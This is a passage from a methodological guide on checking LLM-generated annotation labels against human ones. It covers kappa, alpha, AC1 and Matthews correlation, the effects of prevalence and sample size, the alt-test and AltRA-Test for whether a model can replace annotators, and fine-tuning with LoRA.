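The same choice exists for a yes-or-no category, because "no" has an F1 too. In the worked table, the F1 is 0.54 for "yes" and 0.97 for "no", so the macro F1 is 0.75 and the weighted F1 is 0.95. A paper that gives only "F1" for such a task could be reporting any of 0.54, 0.75 or 0.95.

### Correcting for chance

Two annotators who never read the texts would still agree on many of them, especially if both nearly always answered "no". Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, measures how far the annotators got beyond that level:

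kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is calculated from how often each annotator uses each label. In the worked table, the person puts 5% of texts in the category and the model puts in 8%. If their choices were unrelated, both would say "yes" to 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.4% of texts and "no" to 0.95 × 0.92 = 87.4%, so they would agree on 87.8% by chance. Perfect agreement would be 12.2 points above chance, and the observed agreement of 94% is 6.2 points above it, so kappa is 6.2/12.2 = 0.51. Kappa would be the same if the person and the model swapped places, so using it doesn't require assuming that either of them is right.

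Krippendorff's alpha, the usual choice in communication research, starts from disagreement. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) defines it as 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the expected disagreement. Here the observed disagreement is 60 texts in 1,000, or 0.06. For the expected disagreement, the researcher pools all 2,000 labels, of which 130 are "yes" and 1,870 are "no", and works out how often two labels drawn at random would differ:

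2 × 130 × 1,870 / (2,000 × 1,999) = 0.1216

Alpha is then 1 − 0.06/0.1216 = 0.51. With two annotators and a reasonable number of texts, alpha is usually very close to kappa. Its main practical advantage is that it also works with more than two annotators, missing labels and ordered scales.

The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how strongly the two sets of labels are related, and is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation:

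(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For the worked table, the Matthews correlation is 31,000/59,127 = 0.52, and kappa can be written as 31,000/61,000 = 0.51. The denominators are, respectively, the geometric and arithmetic means of 80 × 950 and 50 × 920. These products are equal when the model and the person flag the same number of texts, so the two scores then match. The further apart their totals are, the lower kappa is relative to the Matthews correlation.

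That can change which model scores higher. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, show that with unbalanced data a worse classifier can have the higher kappa. A second model might find all 50 members but wrongly flag 100 other texts. Its kappa would be lower than the first model's (0.46 against 0.51), but its Matthews correlation would be higher (0.55 against 0.52). Which model is worse depends on whether the researcher will check the flagged texts by hand, which favours the second, or count them, which favours the first.

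### Low kappa despite high agreement

Kappa depends on prevalence as well as on how well the model labels. Suppose the model from the worked table labels a collection where half of the texts belong to the category, with the same recall and specificity as before. Out of 1,000 texts, it finds 350 of the 500 members and wrongly flags about 24 of the others. Accuracy falls from 94% to 83%, because the model gets members wrong more often than other texts and there are now more of them. Kappa rises from 0.51 to 0.65, because the expected agreement has fallen to 50%.

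In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa. The first is that annotators can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa when one label dominates. The second is that kappa can be higher when the annotators use the labels at different rates. Suppose two people both say "yes" to 400 texts, both say "no" to 200 and disagree on 400. If the disagreements split evenly, kappa is 0.17. If the first person said "yes" in all 400 disagreements, kappa is 0.29, although the second person was plainly using a stricter rule. Alpha is 0.17 in both cases, which is a good reason to prefer it when annotators differ in how readily they say "yes".

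Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a different correction, AC1, to deal with these paradoxes. Kappa's expected agreement treats every text as one that the annotators might have guessed. Gwet instead assumes that an annotator is certain about some texts and flips a fair coin for the rest, so only the coin flips can produce agreement by chance. The share of guessed texts can't be observed, so Gwet estimates it as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" labels. This estimate is 100% when the labels split evenly and falls towards zero when one label dominates. Half of the guesses will agree by luck, so the chance term is 2π(1 − π).

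In the worked table, π is the average of 5% and 8%, or 6.5%. The estimated share of guessed texts is 24%, the chance term is 0.12, and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.12)/(1 − 0.12) = 0.93. AC1 has the same form as kappa but subtracts 0.12 for chance agreement, whereas kappa subtracts 0.88.

The table below gives the scores for this model at three levels of prevalence. The last column is for an annotator that labels every text "no".

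| Score | Model, 1% prevalence | Model, 5% | Model, 50% | Always "no", 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.94 | undefined |
| F1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.65 | −0.03 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.67 | undefined |
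| Gwet's AC1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

The annotator that labels every item "no" has higher accuracy and a higher AC1 than the model that found 35 of the 50 members, so a researcher choosing between them on AC1 would pick the annotator that finds none of the members.

Many researchers have adopted AC1 all the same. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, compared the two measures on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients and helped to popularise AC1. *High agreement and high prevalence* (2017) concludes that AC1 would always be appropriate, because its values are in line with the observed agreement.

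AC1's closeness to the observed agreement is also the main objection to it. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case in which the annotators agree on only one of the two labels, and kappa is negative while AC1 is very close to the observed agreement. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) gives a similar example, in which two raters each say "yes" to 90% of cases and never say "no" to the same one. They agree on 80% of cases, the minimum possible at those rates, yet kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

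Vach and Gerke trace this to Gwet's chance term, 2π(1 − π), which is the probability that two annotators *disagree* if they label independently and each answer "yes" at rate π. The term shrinks as one label comes to dominate, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. They think the problems with kappa are exaggerated and arise partly because any reasonable measure has to depend on prevalence. They regard the pressure on researchers to switch to AC1 as "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

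When a category is rare and the purpose is to find its few members, the low kappa is the more useful score. Gwet's criticism of kappa's baseline has merit, because annotators don't guess on obvious cases, such as whether a cake recipe is a threat against an election official. But lopsided labels are poor evidence that the annotators were certain, since they could just as easily come from an annotator that gives every text the same label without reading it.

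*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 models to label 69,290 conference papers and Gemma 4 26B (both 2026) to relabel a sample. One question was whether abstracts about racial harm described it in the vocabulary of ethics, safety, both or neither. The models agreed on 96% of 245 papers, with an AC1 of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.46. Both answered "ethics" for 230 of the papers. They disagreed on 11 of the 15 papers where at least one model gave another answer, and the low kappa rightly reflects this.

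Kappa alone isn't enough either. In the same project, the question of whether ethics or safety was a real goal of the paper also had a kappa of 0.46, but with 85% agreement and an AC1 of 0.79. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends reporting agreement separately for the positive and negative labels. In the worked table these are 0.54 and 0.97, which are also the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". *The Kappa Coefficient and the Prevalence of a Diagnosis* (2018) recommends always reporting kappa together with the original results. Printing the four cells does this in one line and lets readers calculate another measure if they prefer it.

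### Verbal scales for kappa

Papers often describe kappa values in words, usually with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but recommended the scale as a useful guide.

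Other authors use different words for the same kappa values. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints the scale next to Altman's 1991 version, in which a kappa of 0.15 is "poor" instead of "slight" and 0.85 is "very good" instead of "almost perfect".

The bigger problem is that words like "fair" seem to describe the annotator, but kappa also depends on how common the feature is in the collection. With the same recall and specificity, the model in the worked table is "fair" at 1% prevalence, "moderate" at 5% and "substantial" at 50%. This matters when a project uses a fixed standard to decide which labels to keep. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) kept only the features that met established agreement standards, and found that about 5% of quantitative papers shared their code. If the standard is a minimum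 kappa, an annotator has to be much better to pass on a feature that rare than on a common one.

Applying the scale to AC1 is even more misleading, because the 0.93 from the worked table would count as "almost perfect". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists AC1's lower sensitivity to prevalence as an advantage. However, it agrees with Vach and Gerke that the scale is inappropriate for AC1 and that AC1 and kappa values cannot be compared.

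### Adjudicated labels and individual people

Adjudicated labels come from several people labelling the same texts, with disagreements settled by a vote, a discussion or a senior researcher. They usually contain fewer mistakes than any one person's labels, so agreement with them means something different from agreement with one person.

Suppose that three people each label 90% of texts correctly, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that the majority decides. The majority is then right 97% of the time. Now add a model that is also right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes of its own. The following comparisons are all possible:

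- Two of the people agree with each other on 82% of texts.
- The model agrees with any one person on 82%.
- The model agrees with the majority on 88%.
- Each person agrees with the majority on 91%, because that person's own vote helped to decide it.

The model is exactly as good as each person, but only the first two figures show this. Comparing the model's 88% with the 82% between people would make the model look better than a person, and comparing it with the 91% would make it look worse. Both sides of a comparison have to use the same kind of label, and formal tests of whether a model can replace a person start from this requirement.

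Measured agreement also depends on whose labels the model is compared with. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek V3 and two experts each listed the legal questions that Italian tax courts had decided in the same 20 judgments. The first expert listed 47 questions, the second 37 and the model 30. Of the model's questions, 28 matched the first expert's list and 28 matched the second's, so its recall was 60% against the first expert and 76% against the second.

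### Consistency and accuracy

Repeated runs and reworded inputs show how often a model's label stays the same, but not how often it is right. For example, a model that labels every text "no" is perfectly consistent but misses every text that belongs to the category.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on chatbot replies to requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance. Each model judged 300 replies in English and in five translations. GPT-4o mini's verdict on whether a reply was safe never changed with the language. Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the other models, judged most of the replies unsafe. The study had no human reference labels, so it can't show which model was right, and GPT-4o mini's perfect consistency is not evidence that its verdicts were correct.

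The study also shows that a consistency score can depend on very few labels. When asked whether the chatbot had refused to answer, Gemma 3 27B gave matching labels across languages 99.89% of the time, but its alpha was 0.00. A single differing label among the 1,800 would produce exactly those figures. Llama 3.3 70B's labels matched slightly less often, at 99.78%, but its alpha was 0.67, which would fit about six refusals in total. With so few refusals, neither alpha is much evidence of whether the model can recognise one.

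Agreement between two different models has a similar weakness, because both can make the same mistake. Silva and Oduro had a person label the 131 cases where their two models disagreed, and the person sided with the main model in 96 of them. That check could not find papers that both models mislabelled in the same way. Finding such errors requires human labels for a sample that includes texts on which the models agree.

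### How sample size affects the scores

A validation sample gives an estimate of how well the model does on the full collection, and another sample would give a slightly different one. A 95% confidence interval shows the likely size of this variation. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

The intervals below are for samples with the same proportions as the worked table. The intervals for accuracy, recall and precision use Wilson's method, which works better than the textbook formula for small samples and for shares near 0 or 1. The kappa intervals use a large-sample formula and are only approximate for a sample of 100 texts.

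| Score | Estimate | 100 texts | 500 texts | 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.92 to 0.96 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.93 | 0.50 to 0.84 | 0.56 to 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.74 | 0.30 to 0.59 | 0.33 to 0.55 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.51 | 0.17 to 0.85 | 0.36 to 0.66 | 0.40 to 0.62 |

A random sample of 100 texts is enough to estimate accuracy fairly well, but it is nearly useless for the other scores because it contains only about five members of the category, and roughly one such sample in eight contains two or fewer. The resulting interval for kappa runs from "slight" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. If half of the texts were in the category, the interval from 100 texts would be about 0.51 to 0.80, which is about as narrow as the one from 500 texts here. Alizadeh and colleagues' advice to label 100 to 250 texts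 therefore suits common categories much better than rare ones.

Because precision improves with the square root of the sample size, halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many labels. The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the human reference labels contain errors, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of agreement with flawed labels.

For kappa and other scores without a simple formula, researchers often use the bootstrap. The software draws a new sample of the same size from the labelled texts, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. It does this many times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Silva and Oduro used 2,000 samples for each kappa. Their kappa of 0.46 for the vocabulary of racial harm had a wide interval, 0.19 to 0.69, even with 245 papers, because so few of the papers had any answer other than "ethics".

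When texts come in groups, the bootstrap has to resample whole groups. Piccioli and colleagues resampled court judgments instead of single legal questions, since questions from the same judgment tend to be alike. With only 20 judgments, the model's recall of 60% against the first expert had an interval of 42% to 85%. In a sample of tweets where a few accounts wrote most of the texts, the bootstrap should resample accounts. Resampling single tweets would make the interval too narrow, because 50 tweets from one news outlet carry less information than 50 tweets from 50 outlets.

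## Testing whether a model can stand in for a person

Many projects accept a model's labels once kappa or alpha passes a fixed value, such as 0.7, though people might not reach that value themselves. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people agreed on 20 datasets. Alpha was 0.90 for rating how intense the loneliness in a text was, and 0.20 for judging whether a chatbot conversation was safe. With a cut-off of 0.7, a model that reached 0.75 on loneliness would pass although another person would do clearly better, and a typical person would fail on safety.

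A fairer test is whether another student, hired to label the remaining tweets, would produce better labels than the model.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a statistical test, the alt-test. They recommend at least three people and 50 to 100 texts that all of them label. The test then works as follows:

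1. Leave one person out. For each text, find the share of the remaining people who chose the model's label, and the share who chose the left-out person's label.
2. Count the texts on which the model's share was at least as high as the person's. As a proportion of all texts, this is the model's advantage probability. The person's is the same thing in reverse, and ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance, epsilon, from the person's advantage probability, because the model's labels cost less. Then test whether the model's is significantly higher than what is left.
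4. Do this for each person in turn, and correct for having run several tests.
5. Calculate omega, the share of people the model beat. The model passes if omega is at least 0.5.

The test in step 3 is a paired t-test. If *d* is the person's advantage probability minus the model's, *s* is the standard deviation of this difference across texts and *n* is the number of texts, then

t = (d − epsilon) / (s / √n)

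and a strongly negative value favours the model. Calderon and colleagues suggest an epsilon of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.

### An example with three students

Suppose that students A, B and C and a model label the same 100 tweets as political or not. The students all agree on 78 tweets, but the model's label differs from theirs on 8 of those. On the other 22, A disagrees with the other two students on 4 tweets, B on 6 and C on 12. The model matches the majority on 3 of A's 4 tweets, 5 of B's 6 and 9 of C's 12.

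With two labels and three student annotators, most comparisons are ties. The model loses to a student only when its label differs from the one all three students chose, and it beats a student only when it agrees with the other two and that student does not.

| | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets on which the model does better | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Tweets on which the student does better | 8 | 8 | 8 |
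| Ties | 89 | 87 | 83 |
| Model's advantage probability | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Student's advantage probability | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| p-value with epsilon at 0.1 | 0.066 | 0.028 | 0.005 |
| p-value with epsilon at 0.15 | 0.0015 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |

For student A, *d* is 0.05 and *s* is 0.33, so with epsilon at 0.1, t is (0.05 − 0.10) / 0.033, or about −1.5.

The correction for multiple tests is the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. With three people, the first threshold is 0.05 / (3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)) = 0.009, and the other two are double and triple that, 0.018 and 0.027. The model counts as beating the person with the largest p-value that is within its threshold, and everyone with a smaller p-value.

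With epsilon at 0.1, only student C's p-value is low enough, so omega is 1/3 and the model fails. Without the correction, student B's would also have been low enough, and the model would have passed. With epsilon at 0.15, the suggested value for students, the model beats all three. The smallest epsilon at which it passes is about 0.11.

Omega is too coarse for choosing between models, since with three people it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Calderon and colleagues instead use the average of the model's advantage probabilities, which is 0.92 here. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because most of it comes from ties.

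The test also takes up much of a small budget, since three labels for each of 100 tweets use 300 of the 500 labels the project can afford. A project with only one expert can use a variant that checks whether the model or a few cheaper annotators come closer to the expert's labels.

### When one label dominates

Ties make the basic test unsafe for rare categories. Suppose only 5 of the 100 tweets belong to the category, and all three students label every tweet correctly. A program that always answers "no" ties with each student on 95 tweets and loses on 5. With epsilon at 0.1, its p-value against each student is 0.012, low enough to beat all three. It therefore passes with an omega of 1, even though it identified none of the 5 tweets in the category.

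Calderon and colleagues correct for this problem by weighting each text by the total number of texts divided by the number that share its label. A text's label is the majority label among the people who have not been left out. In the example, each of the 5 tweets with the rarer label gets a weight of 100/5 = 20 and each of the other 95 gets 100/95 = 1.05, so the two groups count equally. Weighting raises the difference between a student and the program from 0.05 to 0.5, and the program fails at any sensible epsilon.

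Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is only 19 here. The result now depends almost entirely on five tweets, and a project with a rare category needs many more members of that category than a random sample of 100 will contain.

This happened with real data too. Experts rating a set of news summaries gave the top mark for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B was the only model that also gave top marks most of the time, so it passed the unweighted test on that question, with an advantage probability of 0.87 compared with about 0.45 for the other models.

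### How the models of 2024 did

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, two of which were open-weight (Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B). The table gives omega for four of the models on the five tasks with fixed categories, using prompts without examples.

| Task | People and epsilon | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two words (16 labels) | Crowd, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
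| Emotional support in replies to queer teenagers | Experts, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations | Experts, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Framing of climate articles | Skilled, 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment about aspects of restaurants | Crowd, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The closed models did better than the open ones. Across the eight datasets without images, GPT-4o passed on six, Llama 3.1 on three and Mistral 7B on one. But both open models were small, and the researchers say they would have to test more sizes before drawing broader conclusions about open models.

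On five of the datasets they also tried three other methods: putting four examples in the prompt, step-by-step reasoning, and a majority vote over several models and prompts. Examples helped most often, but not reliably. Adding them raised GPT-4o-mini's average omega on the summaries from 0 to 0.77, but lowered GPT-4o's on emotional support from 0.55 to 0.03. Reasoning made the results worse in 45% of cases, and voting did no better than examples alone. Across all the methods, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets.

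### Replacing one label at a time

The alt-test needs people who have each labelled a good number of texts, and many projects don't have them. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated ten pairs of texts. Ten pairs were far too few for a separate test against each person, so the researchers dropped omega and reported only the advantage probability.

AltRA-Test, which Omar and colleagues published in November 2026, avoids the problem by ignoring who gave which label. (The group includes all three of the alt-test's inventors.) It needs at least three human labels per text and repeats the following steps several hundred times:

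1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the labelled texts and pick three human labels for each.
2. Calculate alpha for these labels.
3. Replace one of the three labels for each text, chosen at random, with the model's label, and calculate alpha again.
4. Take the change in alpha and add a margin of 0.1 × (1 − human alpha).

The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the rounds. If alpha between people is 0.70, the margin is 0.03, so the mixed panel's alpha has to stay reliably above 0.67. This means adding the model may increase disagreement by up to a tenth. Two of the three pairs in a mixed panel involve the model, so it may disagree with people about 15% more often than they disagree with each other, provided it uses each label about as often as they do.

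In the earlier example, two students disagree on 14.7% of tweets on average, while the model and a student disagree on 17.0%. That is 16% more, so the model narrowly fails. The program that always answers "no" fails by a wide margin because it would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated data, where they knew whether the model was better or worse than the people. With 200 texts and four labels, the test accepted 98% of the better models and about 1% of the worse ones. With 100 texts, it accepted 88% of the better models. On yes-or-no tasks, which are harder, it accepted only 82% of the better models even with 200 texts. At the same rate of wrong acceptances, the test accepted more of the better models than the alt-test did.

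On real data, the two tests gave the same result for only 68 of 94 model-dataset pairs. Nine models passed AltRA-Test for detecting irony and none passed the alt-test, while for chatbot safety four passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the alt-test. Nobody knows which results were correct, so a researcher should at least choose the test before seeing the results.

### How newer open-weight models do

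Omar and colleagues applied AltRA-Test to 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. For some of these models, the table shows the number of datasets on which each passed with at least one prompting method. The totals differ because some models don't accept every kind of input.

| Model | Weights | Datasets passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Closed | 16 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | Closed | 9 of 17 |
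| GPT-5.6 Terra (2026) | Closed | 8 of 17 |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | Open | 8 of 17 |
| Qwen3 14B (2025) | Open | 5 of 12 |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | Open | 4 of 12 |
| Gemma 3 4B (2025) | Open | 2 of 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Open | 2 of 12 |

Gemma 3 12B, which runs on a single graphics processor, did as well as one of OpenAI's 2026 models, but Google's closed models were far ahead. None of the open models had more than 14 billion parameters or came out after 2025, so current open models may well do better.

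Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the choice of model. With the default prompt, every model, even the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, but none passed on hate speech, persuasiveness or loneliness.

Judging a model by its best prompt favours the model. With the default prompt, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs passed, and with the best prompt for each, 95 did. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the alt-test to the scoring of student answers on 103 criteria and found a passing combination of model and prompt for 90 of them. But it ran 5,787 tests, about 56 per criterion, and only 42% passed. Some of the 90 may have passed by chance, which is another reason to keep separate texts for a final check.

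### Epsilon is a judgement

Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with epsilon above 0.3, and that nearly every model failed with epsilon below 0.05. Researchers choose the value within that range. In *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026), with epsilon at 0.1, Gemini Flash and GPT-4-Turbo passed with an omega of 0.67 when given ten examples. At 0.15 or 0.2, the models passed in every setting.

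The suggested epsilon is higher for experts because replacing them saves more money and because they are usually more reliable, which makes them harder to beat. But a wrong label does the same harm to the results however little it cost. With an epsilon of 0.2, a model can pass while being noticeably worse than every expert, which matters if the labels will go into a regression. Reporting the smallest epsilon at which the model passes, such as the 0.11 in the example, would be more informative and would let readers decide whether they can accept it.

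AltRA-Test has the same weakness in a milder form. Its margin adapts to the task, but Omar and colleagues chose the 0.1 in the formula based on their simulations, in which wrong acceptances reached 5% at about 0.135.

### When people agree poorly

Both tests compare the model with the people who happened to label the texts, so careless or confused people make it easier for the model to look like a good replacement. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could pick weak annotators on purpose, and ask researchers to always report how well the people agreed. With AltRA-Test, the margin also grows as people disagree more. In simulations, a model that gave random labels never passed when alpha between people was above 0.1, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. This threshold excludes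 random labels, but a model that passes near it may be as unreliable as the people it replaces.

A weak human baseline can make comparisons between models and people misleading. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and three large open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, on marking and scoring translation errors. For one group of language pairs, three of the four models agreed with people better than people agreed with each other, largely because the people agreed so poorly. For translations into Hindi and Thai, alpha between two rounds of human scores was near zero or negative, while Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other. Most likely, something had gone wrong in one of the rounds. Almaghout and colleagues caution against using such results to justify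 replacing people.

High agreement among people can show just as clearly that a model is a poor substitute for them. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the instructions were to score these zero. People did so, and their alpha was above 0.90. The models gave these translations high scores, and alpha between models and people was negative.

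Even good agreement between people does not guarantee that their labels are correct. Under the alt-test, the ideal model reproduces the majority vote on every text, so if all three students misread a codebook rule in the same way, a model that applies the rule correctly will score worse than they do.

### What an average pass can hide

Weighting stops a program that always answers "no" from passing a yes-or-no test, but with a codebook of many categories, a model can still pass while mislabelling every text in a rare category. Suppose people disagree with each other on 15% of news articles, and 2% of the articles are about defence. A model that gets every defence article wrong but labels the rest like a person would disagree with people on about 16.7% of articles, or 11% more often than they disagree with each other. That is within AltRA-Test's limit, so with enough texts the model could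 pass.

The translation study has a real example of this pattern. In one of its datasets, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people on mistranslations, the most common specific type of error, as well as people agreed with each other (F1 of 0.37 in both cases). On untranslated passages, a much rarer error, F1 between people was 0.12 and all four models scored zero.

A model that passes overall can still fail for one group of people, just as it can fail in one category. When Omar and colleagues used chatbot safety labels from all 123 annotators, four models passed. When they ran the test separately within 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx annotators.

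The remedy is to run a separate test for each category or group that matters to the study, with enough texts in each. A small random sample will not contain enough texts from a rare category.

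## What a few hundred human labels add

The political scientist with 10,000 tweets and 500 human labels can use all of the labels to check the model, or put some of them into training. There are four main routes:

- Zero-shot prompting needs no training labels. The open-weight model works from the codebook, and every human label goes into the validation sample.
- Fine-tuning adjusts the open-weight model's own parameters on labelled tweets.
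- An encoder classifier can learn the category directly from the human labels, without a large language model.
- A student classifier learns from labels that a large model has given to other tweets in the collection, which leaves the human labels free for testing.

Putting a few labelled tweets in the prompt takes even less work, but it does not reliably improve accuracy. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave Llama 1 (2023) two worked examples per category, it became more accurate on 4 of 11 tasks and less accurate on the other 7.

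Most comparisons of these approaches used models from 2022 to 2024. The scores are out of date, but the comparisons are still a fair guide to how many labels each kind of training needs.

### Fine-tuning the open-weight model

Each fine-tuning example consists of the usual prompt, with the codebook and one tweet, followed by the correct label. The software calculates the probability the model gives that label, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise it.

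Adjusting every parameter takes a lot of memory, because the software has to store several extra numbers for each one. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. Most of a model's parameters sit in large matrices. In a 7-billion-parameter model, one of these matrices, W, might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and r columns, and A with r rows and 4,096 columns:

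new W = W + (alpha / r) × B × A

Training changes only the numbers in B and A. When r is 16, there are 131,072 of them, less than 1% as many as in the original. Alpha controls the strength of the correction. Alizadeh and colleagues set r to 16 and alpha to 32, and stored the unchanged parameters in 4 bits to save more memory. They kept r low so that the model would not memorise a small training set.

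Alizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 50 and 1,500 labels, depending on the task, and went through each training set three times. With 250 labels, their settings work out to fewer than 100 updates to a model's weights. FLAN-T5 XL (2022), a small open model from Google, gained an average of 7.7 percentage points in accuracy from 50 labels and 12.4 from 100. The closed GPT-3.5 gained 15.7 and 19.1. Llama 1 at first got worse on some tasks but recovered at around 250 labels. At that point, both open models came close to GPT-3.5's performance before fine-tuning. They therefore recommend 250 training labels for an open model and 50 for GPT-3.5.

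The figure of 250 labels is rough. It averages over tasks with two to fourteen categories, and some of the test sets had only 100 to 200 texts. At 80% accuracy, a test on 100 texts has a margin of error of about 8 points, as large as the gain from the first 50 labels. A single task could easily need half or twice as many labels as the 250 suggested.

*Rethinking Scale* (Carammia, Iacus and Porro, 2024) reports a larger gain in sorting questions from the European Parliament into 19 policy areas. Llama 2 (2023, 7 billion parameters) got 37% right before fine-tuning. After LoRA fine-tuning on 1,272 questions, it got 75% right on 424 new ones. GPT-4, which is closed and far larger, also got 37% right when the prompt simply asked it to choose an area.

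GPT-4 did much better, reaching 76% accuracy, with a longer procedure that took 20 calls per question. It first chose the best-fitting subtopic or "none" in a separate prompt for each of the 19 policy areas, then chose among the remaining areas in a final prompt. GPT-4 could therefore tell the areas apart, but a single short prompt did not make clear how this scheme divides them. Fine-tuning probably helped Llama 2 in a similar way, by teaching it the project's category boundaries.

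Increasing the training set to 1,962 labelled questions helped Llama 2 fit the training texts better, but its accuracy on new texts stayed at about 74%. Kappa among the human coders was only 0.66, so the labels may have been too inconsistent for accuracy to rise much higher.

A second task in the same study suggests that newer models gain less from fine-tuning. Carammia and colleagues fine-tuned several generations of Llama to detect 46 aspects of well-being in tweets, and Llama 3 (2024) improved less than Llama 2. They attribute this to Llama 3's much larger pre-training data. If they are right, a 2026 model will gain even less, partly because it starts from a higher level. The scores are probably too high, because four language models proposed the reference labels and students only deleted the wrong ones. A model was therefore not penalised for missing an aspect that all four had overlooked.

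Training on labels can also make up for a model's smaller size. In a third task, choosing subject categories for research datasets, training on 5,000 labels raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 54% to 85%, level with the 70-billion-parameter version without that training. With 76,110 labels, the smaller model reached 95%. The scoring was lenient, since the model could suggest three categories and needed only one to be correct. Few projects with scarce labels will have even 5,000.

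### Training an encoder on human labels

An encoder classifier gets a general knowledge of language from pre-training, but it learns about the category only from the labelled examples. It therefore needs more of them than a model that can start from the codebook's written definition.

A small encoder trained on enough labels can do very well. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a compact encoder from 2019, on their political tweets and on a second set of 1,000 tweets. The second task was to decide whether a tweet contained an "exemplar", a person whom a journalist mentions to illustrate a story. DistilBERT had the best scores on both tasks, though GPT-4 matched it on the political one. None of the open models, including Llama 3.1 8B (2024), matched it on either.

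The exemplar task helps explain the advantage. GPT-4 found as few as 10% of the exemplars with a generic prompt, which named the category but didn't define it, while DistilBERT had been trained on hundreds of tweets that showed how the codebook uses the word. The missing definition explains only part of the gap, because prompts with a definition generally improved the language models only slightly, and their precision stayed low. The researchers didn't fine-tune any of the language models, so it's unclear whether the same labels would have helped them more than they helped DistilBERT.

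The study used five-fold cross-validation to get the most out of 1,000 labels. The software splits the tweets into five groups, trains a model on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each group has been the test group once. Every tweet is therefore used for both training and testing, but never both in the same run.

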